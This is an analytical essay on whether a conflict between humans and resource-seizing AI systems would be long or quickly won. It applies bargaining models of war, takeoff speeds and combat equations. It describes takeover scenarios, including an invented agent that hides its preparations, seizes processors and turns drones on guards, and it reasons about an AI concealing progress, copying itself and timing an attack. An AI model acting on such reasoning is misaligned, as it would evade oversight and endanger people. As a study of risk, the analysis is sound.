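# Would a conflict between humans and AI systems that seize resources be long, or would a single AI win quickly?

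## The dispute and the terms it depends on

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One of the oldest worries in the field is that AI systems might take computers, money, infrastructure or weapons against their owners' wishes, and then resist attempts to get them back. Writers who take this possibility seriously disagree about how the struggle would go. Some expect a single AI system to win within days or months, perhaps before most people know that a fight has begun. Others doubt that any one system would get so far ahead of everyone else.

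In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces the expectation that the conflict would end abruptly to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, thought this process might finish in days or even hours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2005 about the "singleton", a permanent world government with one decision-making agency, and argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the first project to complete the process might be able to create one.

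The economist Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Matthew Barnett of the start-up Mechanize expect AI to improve more gradually and in many places at once, among companies, governments and other AI systems of comparable strength. Barnett adds that most AI systems would do better by trading than by fighting. This view does not imply a long war, because gradual change among many actors is also compatible with humans shutting down a misbehaving system within hours, with a settlement, and with a quick defeat after a slow decline.

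People who agree about how quickly an AI could win may still disagree about whether humans would control it. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sorted expert statements into three doctrines. The "dominance" doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can easily neutralise every opponent. The "extinction" doctrine holds that humans will lose control of such an AI altogether. The "replacement" doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without giving anyone the means to prevail over everybody else. Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree about the pace, but disagree about whether a human will still give the orders at the end. Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts hedge across the three doctrines.

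### Seizing resources, and why an AI might do it

Seizing resources means taking or keeping computing power, money, infrastructure, territory or weapons against the will of the people entitled to them. If a company puts an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal) in charge of a data centre, the agent seizes the data centre when it refuses to hand it back. An agent that lawfully sells its services and rents servers with the proceeds gains power but seizes nothing. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that an AI could gain power mainly through peaceful business of this sort. In the smallest of Carlsmith's examples, a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In the largest, a system has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Such a system is a rogue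 AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of its developer and of any other human.

The usual explanation for why an AI would seize resources is that more power, more resources and a better chance of survival help with almost any goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) presents this common argument, which doesn't depend on the AI being malicious or conscious. Extra computing power, for instance, lets a system run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems. An agent that plans well therefore has an incentive to acquire such things whatever its final goal. If it is "misaligned", meaning that its aims differ from those its developers intended, perhaps nobody will be willing to give it what it seeks.

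Whether real systems would act on that incentive is a separate dispute. Rendall and colleagues are uncertain whether the goals of a vastly superhuman AI would conflict with human ones. In 2021, Carlsmith used six premises to estimate about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. A year later, he had raised his estimate to above 10 per cent. The question of how long a conflict would last is about what would happen after a seizure, assuming one had occurred.

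### What makes an advantage decisive

Most of the argument depends on Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition: a lead, in technology and in other respects, that is sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder may be a state, a company or an AI.

Being much stronger than an opponent is not enough to dominate it completely. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all of which ended in failure despite the gap in power. Iraq fits least well, because the invasion did topple the government and the trouble came afterwards. The power needed for domination also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough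 today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because a ruler has to be safe from attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Pimpale finds Bostrom's wording too loose to test and proposes a narrower standard. An actor has a decisive advantage if it could, alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop, and if it might plausibly choose to do so. The second condition departs from Bostrom, who treated having the advantage as separate from being willing to use it. Pimpale gives the example of a germ that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might use it, but it would give a democracy no decisive advantage because a democracy would not use it. The same reasoning applies to an AI. Carlsmith considers a system whose developers have trained out any tendency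 to harm people directly but have otherwise failed to give it the right aims. Such a system could seek power without using the deadliest means, which would make a quick victory harder.

An AI can do terrible damage well below this level. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) introduced the weaker notion of a major strategic advantage, meaning enough capability to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018), a summary published before the chapter, defines a catastrophe as serious harm on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI could cause one without superhuman intelligence. Whoever controls the arsenal of a nuclear power could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, and an AI might need to excel only at hacking, designing pathogens or manipulating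 people.

How long a conflict lasts depends partly on whether an AI's advantage is decisive or only major. An AI with a decisive advantage can end a conflict when it chooses, while one with only a major advantage can start a conflict without being able to finish it, and may have reasons to do so. Sotala imagines several AI systems that each act early, despite poor odds, because they fear a more capable rival is about to move. In this scenario, society suffers a series of catastrophic attacks but contains them all.

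### Takeoff and the number of winners

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years or decades, though Pimpale counts anything from months to years as slow, and expects a takeoff at least that slow from the methods behind today's language models. If one project goes through takeoff in a week, it finishes before its rivals have started. If takeoff lasts for years, several projects are likely to be partway through at the same time, none with a large lead, so Pimpale judges a decisive advantage less likely.

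Speed is still an imperfect guide. Carlsmith distinguishes fast takeoff from *concentrated* takeoff, in which one actor ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else, and points out that progress can be fast but widely spread. A slow takeoff could also leave one actor far ahead if only that actor had the chips or the money. Concentration affects the length of a conflict more directly than speed does, because it determines how much opposition the leader meets.

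In a single-winner outcome, one AI system, or a set of copies acting as one, holds more power than everyone else together. In a many-actor outcome, several AI systems and human groups hold comparable power. Neither outcome determines how people fare. Carlsmith gives the example of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution rules it. Many competing AI systems could shut humans out just as thoroughly.

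A conflict that begins gradually can still end abruptly. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) argues that the routes can combine, since an AI that has slowly acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to make itself far more powerful. The abrupt and gradual camps may disagree partly because they are considering different stages. Goldstein limits his analysis in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to systems with roughly human-level power, arguing that models of strategic conflict don't apply to mismatches like humans stepping on ant-hills. Forecasts of a hard fight against AI at that level and of instant defeat by a vastly stronger AI can both be right.

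### When the clock starts and when it stops

A definition of war can rule out a short one, regardless of the evidence. Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight for some goal. By this definition, a takeover that succeeded in an afternoon would not be a war, however many people it killed.

The length of the conflict depends on which events mark its start and end. It could start when an AI begins to prepare in secret, first seizes resources, or first uses open force. If humans win, it ends when they have removed the AI. If the AI wins, it could end when humans can no longer reverse the result or when all resistance stops.

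An invented case shows how much the length of a conflict depends on which events count as its start and end. In January of the first year, an agent that schedules repairs for a cloud-computing company starts planning a takeover. It breaks no rule that anyone checks. It learns which sites have their own generators and steers the company towards equipment that it can operate remotely. At the start of October in the second year, it first seizes resources, taking a block of processors to run hidden copies of itself. On a Monday at the start of March in the third year, it locks the staff out of the data centres, turns security drones on the guards and cuts off electricity to the nearest military bases. By Wednesday its copies are running on four continents, it controls the power supply that any counter-attack would need, and no government can any longer undo what it has done, although hardly anyone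 realises this. Armed groups keep burning substations until the end of December, when the last of them gives up.

| Clock starts with | Until humans can no longer reverse the result | Until all resistance ends |
|---|---|---|
| Secret preparation | 26 months | 3 years |
| First seizure | 5 months | 15 months |
| Open force | 2 days | 10 months |

The events are the same in every cell, so one writer could call this a two-day conflict and another a three-year conflict while agreeing about what happened.

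Stories of a quick AI victory tend to count only the final strike. In the scenario that Sotala labels the "classic takeover", the AI first gathers influence and resources in secret, and this long preparation allows the strike to be brief. Anyone interested in defence has reason to count the preparation too, since people might notice something and act in the months before the strike. Pimpale asks about a different interval, the "breakout time", which is how long someone would have to control a superintelligence before dominating the world with it. He also asks whether a few hours of control by a rogue employee would be enough.

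It is harder to say when humans have won. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an AI with so many back-up copies that destroying them all would require shutting down the internet or scrapping every existing computer. A government might retake every seized building within a week and still not know for years whether a copy had survived.

### Four courses a conflict could take

People usually ask whether the conflict would be long or a single AI would win quickly, but humans might also win quickly, or there might be no fight. If these two possibilities are left out, every reason to doubt a quick AI victory looks like a reason to expect a long war.

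Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the idea of a *quick AI victory* familiar. It requires the AI side to have something close to a decisive advantage when it openly uses force, but that side need not be a single AI. Goldstein allows for a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or different AI systems united by some agreement. Any of these might win quickly if it could coordinate its actions.

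In a *quick human victory*, people notice the seizure and reverse it. Carlsmith calls this "correction" and thinks it plausible that humans would contain failures of rising severity, including thefts of money and seizures of infrastructure. Each episode might also lead to recalls, new laws or bans that make the next one harder. A quick victory can still involve serious damage, as with Sotala's desperate AI systems, and humans could win quickly several times but eventually lose if nobody fixed the underlying fault.

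A *protracted conflict* is an open struggle that lasts for years because neither side can end it. Goldstein thinks it could be a civil war in which AI systems coordinate too poorly to govern but well enough to disrupt human government with guerrilla tactics. He is especially concerned about states with weak political institutions, where a successful uprising might produce an AI state and, later, wars between that state and human ones.

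*No fight* covers several endings. Humans might give in to a threat. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work when everyone knows about them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only as a surprise, and a side with the first kind may never need to use it. AI systems might also gain control gradually as they replace people in the economy and in government, a path that Amadori and colleagues record among people who believe in extinction. Or the two sides might settle. Goldstein notes that most conflicts never become wars, since fighting destroys things that both sides value. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in a law-review article, propose giving AI systems basic private-law rights, so that many small, profitable exchanges make peace the better strategy for both sides. They accept that catastrophic conflict could still arise in other ways. Carlsmith is more doubtful about any arrangement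 in which humans let a misaligned AI keep what it has taken, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its power, and chances to do so for as long as it remained.

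## What models of war say about how long a conflict would last

Most disputes end without fighting. Political scientists usually explain the exceptions with the bargaining model of war, which treats a war as a failed negotiation. They developed the model for disputes between states, and Goldstein applies it to a dispute between humans and AI systems. It deals mainly with whether two sides fight at all. How long they fight depends on why the bargaining failed and how quickly either side can win.

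### Why a deal usually beats a fight

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why wars happen when both sides know beforehand that fighting is destructive. Whatever outcome a war would produce, both sides would do better to agree to it at the start and avoid the destruction. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why they missed a deal that both preferred to fighting. It is not enough to say that they wanted the same thing, or that no world government stopped them.

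Suppose an AI and a human government both claim a resource worth 100, such as a group of data centres. If they fight, each has a 0.5 chance of taking everything, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40, so the AI's share must be between 40 and 60. In general, if one side wins with probability p, and war costs it c₁ and its opponent c₂ as shares of the prize, both sides prefer peace when the first side's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. In Fearon's example, two people divide $100 and war costs each of them $20, so the range is wider, from $30 to $70.

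A stronger AI gets better terms, but there is still a range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If the AI would win with probability 0.9, war is worth 80 to the AI and nothing to the humans, so any split that gives the AI between 80 and 100 is better for both than fighting. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, whichever side is stronger. But an AI that is almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting would accept only a split that gives it nearly everything, which is one reason Goldstein limits the analysis to systems with roughly human-level power.

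The result depends on the assumptions that both sides recognise there is one true probability of winning, even if their estimates of it differ, and that they can divide the prize or compensate whoever goes without it. Fearon thinks that truly indivisible prizes are rare, because people can add payments, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them. But custom can still prevent such deals. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody would have accepted two kings taking turns.

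The model also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, meaning that each values a guaranteed half of what is at stake at least as much as an even chance of getting all or nothing. Fearon finds this plausible for heads of state, since a leader who loved such gambles would eventually lose the state. The assumption is less clearly plausible for an AI, whose attitude to risk would come from its training and might be unlike that of any successful politician.

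### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Overconfidence on both sides can make a deal impossible. If the resource and costs stay the same, but the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and the humans put theirs at 0.6, the AI wants at least 60 and the humans want at least 50, which together exceed the 100 available. No deal is possible when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs, measured as a share of the resource's value. Here the sum exceeds 1 by 0.3, and the combined costs are 0.2.

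Goldstein, in a January 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, expects this kind of failure to be unusually common between humans and AI. Developers measure AI systems largely by the share of test questions they answer correctly, and nobody knows how to convert that score into a chance of winning a war. Engineers cannot read a system's plans from its inner workings, and a system that behaves predictably in testing may surprise them elsewhere. Human rivals can often study their past wars with each other, but the first war between humans and AI would have no precedent. Some weapons that work against people, such as germs, would not affect software.

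Uncertainty alone doesn't cause a war, because both sides could be equally unsure and agree on even odds. Goldstein gives reasons to expect their estimates to diverge. Humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same data, and each has a motive to bluff about its strength. Humans may also be overconfident. People who regard AI as a docile tool may put their chance of victory at 100% and see nobody to negotiate with. In the example, they would then demand at least 90, leaving at most 10 for an AI that expects to get 40 by fighting.

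### When one side would later break the deal

Two sides that agree about the odds of winning may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose a resource yields 100 in each of two periods. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.1 after the AI has improved. Whoever wins a war now keeps the resource for both periods, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the humans.

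Peace is worth less to the humans than attacking, however generous the AI is in the first period. The most it can give them then is the whole 100. In the second period the AI could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it will not accept less, and the humans can expect at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to them, so they attack.

War now is worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the AI and 130 to the humans, so together they get 180 of a possible 200. Each would be 10 better off with a deal that gave 140 to the humans and 60 to the AI. But under that deal the AI would have to leave the humans 40 in the second period and keep only 60, when it could get 80 by fighting. The humans know this and do not believe its promise. The deal fails because of a commitment problem, meaning that one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

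The humans' choice depends heavily on the size of the shift. With these numbers, war becomes the better choice only if their later chance falls below 0.2. If it were 0.3, the best peace would be worth 140 and they would have no reason to attack. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals may be able to manage a gradual shift in power by bargaining, but that a sudden jump is more dangerous. Goldstein expects AI to cause large and possibly sudden shifts. More data and computing power have so far improved AI systems in a fairly regular way, but some abilities have seemed to appear abruptly, and AI systems that help build better ones could speed up progress.

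Some bargains would shift power between humans and an AI. If humans persuade an AI to accept an off-switch, it becomes weaker in every later dispute, and if they let it improve itself, it becomes stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power somewhat. The dispute between Israel and Syria over the Golan Heights is similar, because whoever holds the high ground has an advantage in the next fight.

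A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme version of such a shift. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's model to study rival countries. Normally a country that breaks a treaty risks losing trade and allies, but nobody can punish a country with a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligent AI would more likely than not gain one, so its rivals might attack beforehand. A reader who had studied the same question put the chance below 10 per cent, because it is very hard to disable an enemy's nuclear forces reliably. Delaney's reasoning also applies to an AI acting for itself, though an AI may care even less about losing allies.

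One remedy is to make peace more profitable, which the private-law rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems are meant to do. In the two-period example, suppose peaceful trade creates an extra 15 in the second period and war would prevent it. The AI still insists on 80 in that period, but the humans can now get up to 35. Over both periods, peace can give them up to 135, more than the 130 they expect from war. The remedy is weaker if the AI takes the gains from trade for itself, or if it expects that it will soon no longer need human partners.

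*The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, lists the costs of peace as a separate reason for rational states to fight. Humans facing a hostile AI might, for example, have to guard every large data centre indefinitely. If that would be a greater burden than a war, they would have less reason to bargain, even if the balance of power stayed the same.

### Why a limited war might be hard to keep limited

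Some wars end before either side is helpless. Two sides may fight over a border region, avoid each other's cities and stop when one has improved its bargaining position. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a simple game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so its decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

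Human enemies often settle those expectations without discussing them. They rely on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Many of these limits depend on both sides being vulnerable in the same way. For example, an army may spare enemy civilians because it has civilians of its own to protect.

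An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory to protect, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Distance may not limit the fighting either. Human armies weaken as they move away from home, which gives countries on different continents some safety from one another, but software loses little by crossing an ocean. Goldstein suggests creating artificial focal points, for example by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, or by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Without such focal points, a war that both sides would prefer to keep small may have no natural stopping place before one side is defeated.

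When Goldstein posted the paper's introduction online, one reader doubted that an AI would negotiate any more than a hurricane would. If that is right, the bargaining model doesn't explain how such a war would start, but it still implies that the war would last until one side won, because nobody could end it by agreement.

### Whether a stronger AI would gain by fighting

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argues more hopefully that an AI whose aims differ from ours could do better by trading than by fighting. It could sell its labour, become very rich within the law and buy most of what it wants. A violent takeover would use up resources, provoke resistance from humans and rival AI systems, and perhaps end in the AI's destruction. Trade can be the better choice even if takeover is easy, because weaker humans are easier to defeat but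 also obstruct the AI less, so it gains less by defeating them. Barnett adds that people already live among others who do not share their values, and rarely try to overthrow one another.

One reply is that the prize may be far larger than the losses from war. To an AI that could build industry across the solar system, fifty years of repairs after a war on Earth might be a trivial delay. In the bargaining model, a much larger prize leaves only a very narrow range of splits that both sides prefer to war. If the prize is worth 10,000 and each side still loses 10 by fighting, two evenly matched sides can agree only on splits between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent. Slight overconfidence is then enough to rule out every deal. Weak humans might also matter more than Barnett allows, because they remain an indirect threat as long as they can build new AI systems with other aims.

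Another reply is that an AI with an edge over humans may expect to lose it, perhaps because other AI systems will soon help humans train a better-behaved successor. Lawful wealth might not protect the AI, since a government with hard power could tax that wealth away or confiscate it. This reverses the roles in the two-period example, so the AI is the declining side and has the motive to attack early. Barnett doubts that misaligned systems would act as one group, but he agrees that transferring a great deal of power within a few years is a problem. This reply matters more for the length of a conflict than the one about the prize, because an AI that expects to lose its edge cannot wait until victory is certain.

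### How the cause of a war affects its length

Fighting tends to resolve a disagreement about the odds. In the earlier example the two estimates added up to 1.3, and a few lost battles might be enough to bring the total below 1.2, where a deal becomes possible again. The sides also learn from offers, because a side that rejects a good offer shows that it expects to do well. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, reviews several models of this process. In one by Robert Powell, states that are unsure about each other's costs avoid war if they can exchange offers quickly, while states that are unsure about the odds may fight, but not for long. In Branislav Slantchev's model each round of fighting moves some territory, and Fearon takes it to suggest that there would be very little war if offers were rapid.

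Winning battles does not solve a commitment problem in the same way, because an AI that survives will still grow stronger and still have reason to break its word. Fearon notes that when commitment is the only obstacle to peace, the war ends only when one side defeats the other or when something from outside, such as a guarantor, makes a deal enforceable. In the Second World War, the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943, in large part because they did not believe they could hold Hitler to an agreement. Fearon also mentions a model by Leventoğlu and Slantchev in which peace becomes possible after the war has destroyed so much that a surprise attack would no longer be worthwhile.

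Wars over commitment problems can't end early by agreement, but this makes them long only if neither side can win soon. For example, if an AI can disable every army in a week, the war would last only that long.

Fearon doubts that either cause alone explains long past wars, because many of them, including the Troubles in Northern Ireland, ended in a settlement after the two sides had apparently learned something by fighting. He therefore combines the two causes in a model where a government faces rebels who are either weak or strong. The government can never destroy strong rebels, but it has some chance of destroying weak ones in each period of fighting. It would like to make a stingy offer that only weak rebels accept. Weak rebels refuse, because accepting would reveal their weakness and the government would then cut the offer further. The government therefore makes offers it knows the rebels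 will reject, and fights to find out which kind it faces. If the rebels survive long enough, it concludes they are probably strong and offers terms that either kind would accept.

A hypothetical example shows how slow this learning can be. Suppose the government begins 80 per cent sure that the rebels are weak, and weak rebels have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each month. The government should still think it 53 per cent likely that the rebels are weak after a year of fighting without a result, and 24 per cent likely after two years.

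A rogue AI could put humans in a similar position. A weak one has all its copies in a few known buildings, while a strong one has back-ups that nobody can find. Humans would like to offer terms that only the weak one would accept, but accepting them would reveal that humans could safely delete it. So the weak AI refuses, and humans keep searching. Faster offers shorten the process in Powell's model, but in Fearon's the fighting can last for a long time even when the interval between offers shrinks towards zero, because the government learns from the rebels' survival and not from their replies. Negotiators that work at machine speed therefore might not shorten a conflict with an AI.

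### Two illustrations of length

Models of war can test the seemingly obvious claim that a conflict will last longer if a decisive advantage is harder to gain. They cannot predict how long a war between humans and AI would last, because nobody has observed one.

For the first illustration, suppose that in each month of open fighting the AI has a constant chance *a* of winning outright and humans have a constant chance *h*. The expected length of the fighting is then 1/(*a* + *h*) months, and the AI eventually wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *h*). The numbers below are invented.

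| AI's monthly chance of victory | Humans' monthly chance of victory | Expected length | Chance that the AI wins in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 2 months | 98% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 9 months | 91% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 25 months | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9 months | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 2 months | 2% |

From the top row to the middle row, victory becomes harder for the AI and the conflict gets longer, as the claim predicts. Below the middle row, the AI's position is even worse, but the conflict gets shorter because humans can now win it. The claim is therefore true only if whatever weakens the AI does not strengthen humans too much. Spreading military command over many bunkers might lower the AI's chance of a quick victory without helping humans to remove it. A reliable way to cut off power to every large data centre would lower that chance and also help humans to remove the AI, so it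 would tend to produce a quick human victory.

An evenly matched war can still be short. If each side has a 0.3 chance of winning every month, the expected length is under two months. The expected length is greatest when both sides have a low chance of winning each month. Actual lengths also vary widely around the average. In the middle row, half of the wars would end within about 17 months, but about one in eleven would last more than five years.

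The second illustration is the square law of combat, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War. Two forces shoot at each other, and each loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. If A and B are the starting numbers, with A the larger, and each unit destroys enemy units at the same rate *k*, then

dA/dt = −*k*B and dB/dt = −*k*A.

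The smaller force reaches zero after artanh(B/A)/*k*, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This time grows without limit as B/A approaches 1. If *k* is 0.1 per month, a force half the size of its opponent lasts 5.5 months, one 90 per cent as large lasts 15 months, and one 99 per cent as large lasts 26 months. Two equal forces wear each other down for ever without a winner.

As the two forces approach equality, the fight gets longer by only about a year each time the gap between them shrinks to a tenth of its size. Halving *k*, the rate at which the sides inflict losses on each other, doubles the fight's length whatever the balance. A long conflict of this kind is therefore more likely to happen because the two sides have trouble hurting each other than because they are perfectly matched. Humans and AI might well have that trouble if human soldiers are hard to reach from a data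 centre and copies of the AI are hard to find.

Neither illustration allows for surrender or settlement, a surprise attack that destroys half of one side in the first hour, or a third party that joins in. Lanchester's equations also assume that each side can see its targets and that neither receives reinforcements, but an AI might add to its forces by copying itself onto every computer it captured.

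If the two sides in the first illustration also have a constant monthly chance *s* of reaching a deal, the expected length becomes 1/(*a* + *h* + *s*). When each side's monthly chance of victory is 0.02, a 0.06 monthly chance of a deal cuts the expected length from 25 months to 10. If the sides have a commitment problem that nothing can solve, *s* is zero.

The assumption that each side's monthly chance of winning stays constant is the most doubtful one when applied to AI. If both sides start at 0.02 and the AI's chance doubles every six months while the humans' does not change, half of such wars would end within about a year, compared with 17 months when both chances are constant, and the AI would win more of them. Humans could slow the AI's improvement by cutting off the chips and electricity it needs, or could improve their own forces with AI systems that remained loyal.

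### The choice of when to attack

The rows of the table are not equally likely, because an AI that can choose when to fight will avoid bad moments. Suppose it would win today with probability 0.5, after an expected 25 months of fighting, and in a year with probability 0.98, after two months. If it waits, humans may discover or replace it, in which case it gets nothing. Waiting is still better if the AI puts that risk below about 49 per cent. A patient AI with a secure position therefore does not start long wars on purpose. It behaves harmlessly until it expects a quick victory, so people could infer little from a long peace about how the eventual conflict would go.

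If companies replace their systems every few months, or if inspectors are about to find a hidden copy, an AI may do better to attack immediately than to wait. Most such attacks would come from systems that were not ready, which makes quick human victories and long fights more likely. Better detection could therefore make conflicts start sooner but also make them easier for humans to win.

Humans also choose when to fight, and in the two-period example they attack while their chance of winning is still 0.7. An AI that foresees this has a reason to hide its progress, which makes it harder for either side to judge the odds. If both sides chose well, most wars would begin when one side was strongly favoured, and few would start in the middle of the table. Long wars would come mainly from misjudgement, or from a side having to fight before it was ready.

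Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, explains why an AI's choice about whether to attempt takeover is more complicated when takeover is not easy. In the classic argument for AI risk, the system can take over with near certainty and in many different ways. It can ignore the consequences of failure, and if it has been trained to avoid lying or killing, it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it counts as either. Even a very small gain then makes takeover worthwhile. Carlsmith uses Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make a single paperclip and conquers the world to check that the paperclip exists. If the attempt carried even a 1 per cent chance of losing the paperclip, conquest would look much less attractive.

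When an attack has a real chance of failing, the AI has to weigh it against its best harmless option. In a later essay, Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money if she must spend it in hiding, how she feels about stealing, and how bad prison would be. Suppose the AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and its best harmless option at 60. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 0.6. If failure is worth −50 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.73. If failure is worth 0 but the harmless option is worth only 10, the threshold falls to 0.1.

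An AI that is content with its situation will therefore attack less often, but will usually have good odds when it does. An AI with little to lose may start a war it will probably not win. One reader of Carlsmith's earlier essay thinks most misaligned systems would have little to lose, because they would place almost no value on anything humans were prepared to offer. The reader also expects them to choose plans that look harmless while improving their position, which would favour a late, sudden attack.

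An AI's time horizon limits the length of the wars it would start. Carlsmith points out that seizing power is useful to an AI only if its goals reach far enough into the future for it to gain the power and then use it. A system whose only goal is to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no use for a three-year war, though it might seize some extra computing power if it could do so in a few seconds. A system asked to manage a company's growth over five years could have a reason to accept a longer conflict.

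All of this assumes that someone decides to start the conflict. Carlsmith notes that a takeover might begin with AI systems that want only somewhat more freedom, more resources or a better chance of survival, and seek world power only later. An AI might copy itself to a few extra servers to avoid deletion, take more to protect itself when humans respond with determination, and end up in an open conflict without ever having weighed it against the alternatives. Neither side would have waited for good odds, so the conflict could start with any balance of power, including one in which neither side can win.

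## How fast a lead in AI could become decisive

AI companies now use AI to develop better AI, which is the main reason to expect the kind of sudden jump in strength that makes war more likely. The leading developer may therefore widen its lead over rivals only a few months behind.

The top few AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that the same few months could amount to a much larger difference in ability once AI can do AI research as well as people can. She thinks there is a good chance that the leading company would quickly build AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems, perhaps too powerful for human institutions or other AI to defend against. The company might sell this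 AI to the police and the armed forces, which would then depend on it, or keep it and develop weapons that threaten even the US military. Cotra is mainly concerned with the power of companies, but if the AI were misaligned and controlled the project, the AI itself would have the lead.

### How three months could become a large lead

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of the tasks AI can complete. If the ability of the best AI systems doubles at that pace, a developer three months ahead of its rival has a system 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as able. If the leader then hands its research over to AI and improves ten times as fast, its system's ability doubles every 12 days. The rival needs another three months to reach the point where the leader did this. By then the leader's system has doubled in ability seven and a half times and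 is 2^7.5, or about 180, times as able as the rival's, though the lead in time is still three months.

This result depends on the leader keeping its discoveries secret. If every discovery leaked immediately, both developers would speed up. The leader would stay 1.7 times ahead, and the rival would need only nine days to reach the leader's current level. If the rival received nine-tenths of the leader's progress as it happened and added nothing of its own, after three months the leader would be 2.8 times ahead, a lead of 18 days at the new pace.

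The leader's advantage may also be temporary. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) lists several ceilings that could stop progress, such as the limits of neural networks on silicon chips or a lack of training data about things people know but cannot put into words. If both developers reach the same ceiling, the rival gets there three months after the leader, so the leader has about three months to use its advantage unless it stops the rival in that time.

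### Why a factor of 180 is hard to interpret

The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings in chess, where a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A chess program that gains 120 points every four months improves in a straight line on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating that opponent double each time.

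If "ability" means these odds, a player with a 1.7-fold lead wins about 63 per cent of games, and one with a 180-fold lead wins more than 99 per cent. If it means efficiency, a 180-fold lead is like having 180 times as many researchers, some of whom will duplicate each other's work. If it means the length of task that a system can finish, much of the lead may come from better reliability. Ord points out that this length could become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it still learned slowly or lacked creativity.

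None of these scales measures power over other people. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unbalanced game, and might be unable to predict chaotic events. An AI with a 180-fold lead in finding software flaws could still fail to disable a weapon with no network connection. But a much smaller lead might be decisive if it let the AI find one flaw in a system everyone depended on.

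### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours suggests testing whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. If they do, each doubling in the number of digital researchers leads to the next until something else runs short; otherwise, each round adds less than the one before. Studies of past research leave the answer uncertain, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance it is yes.

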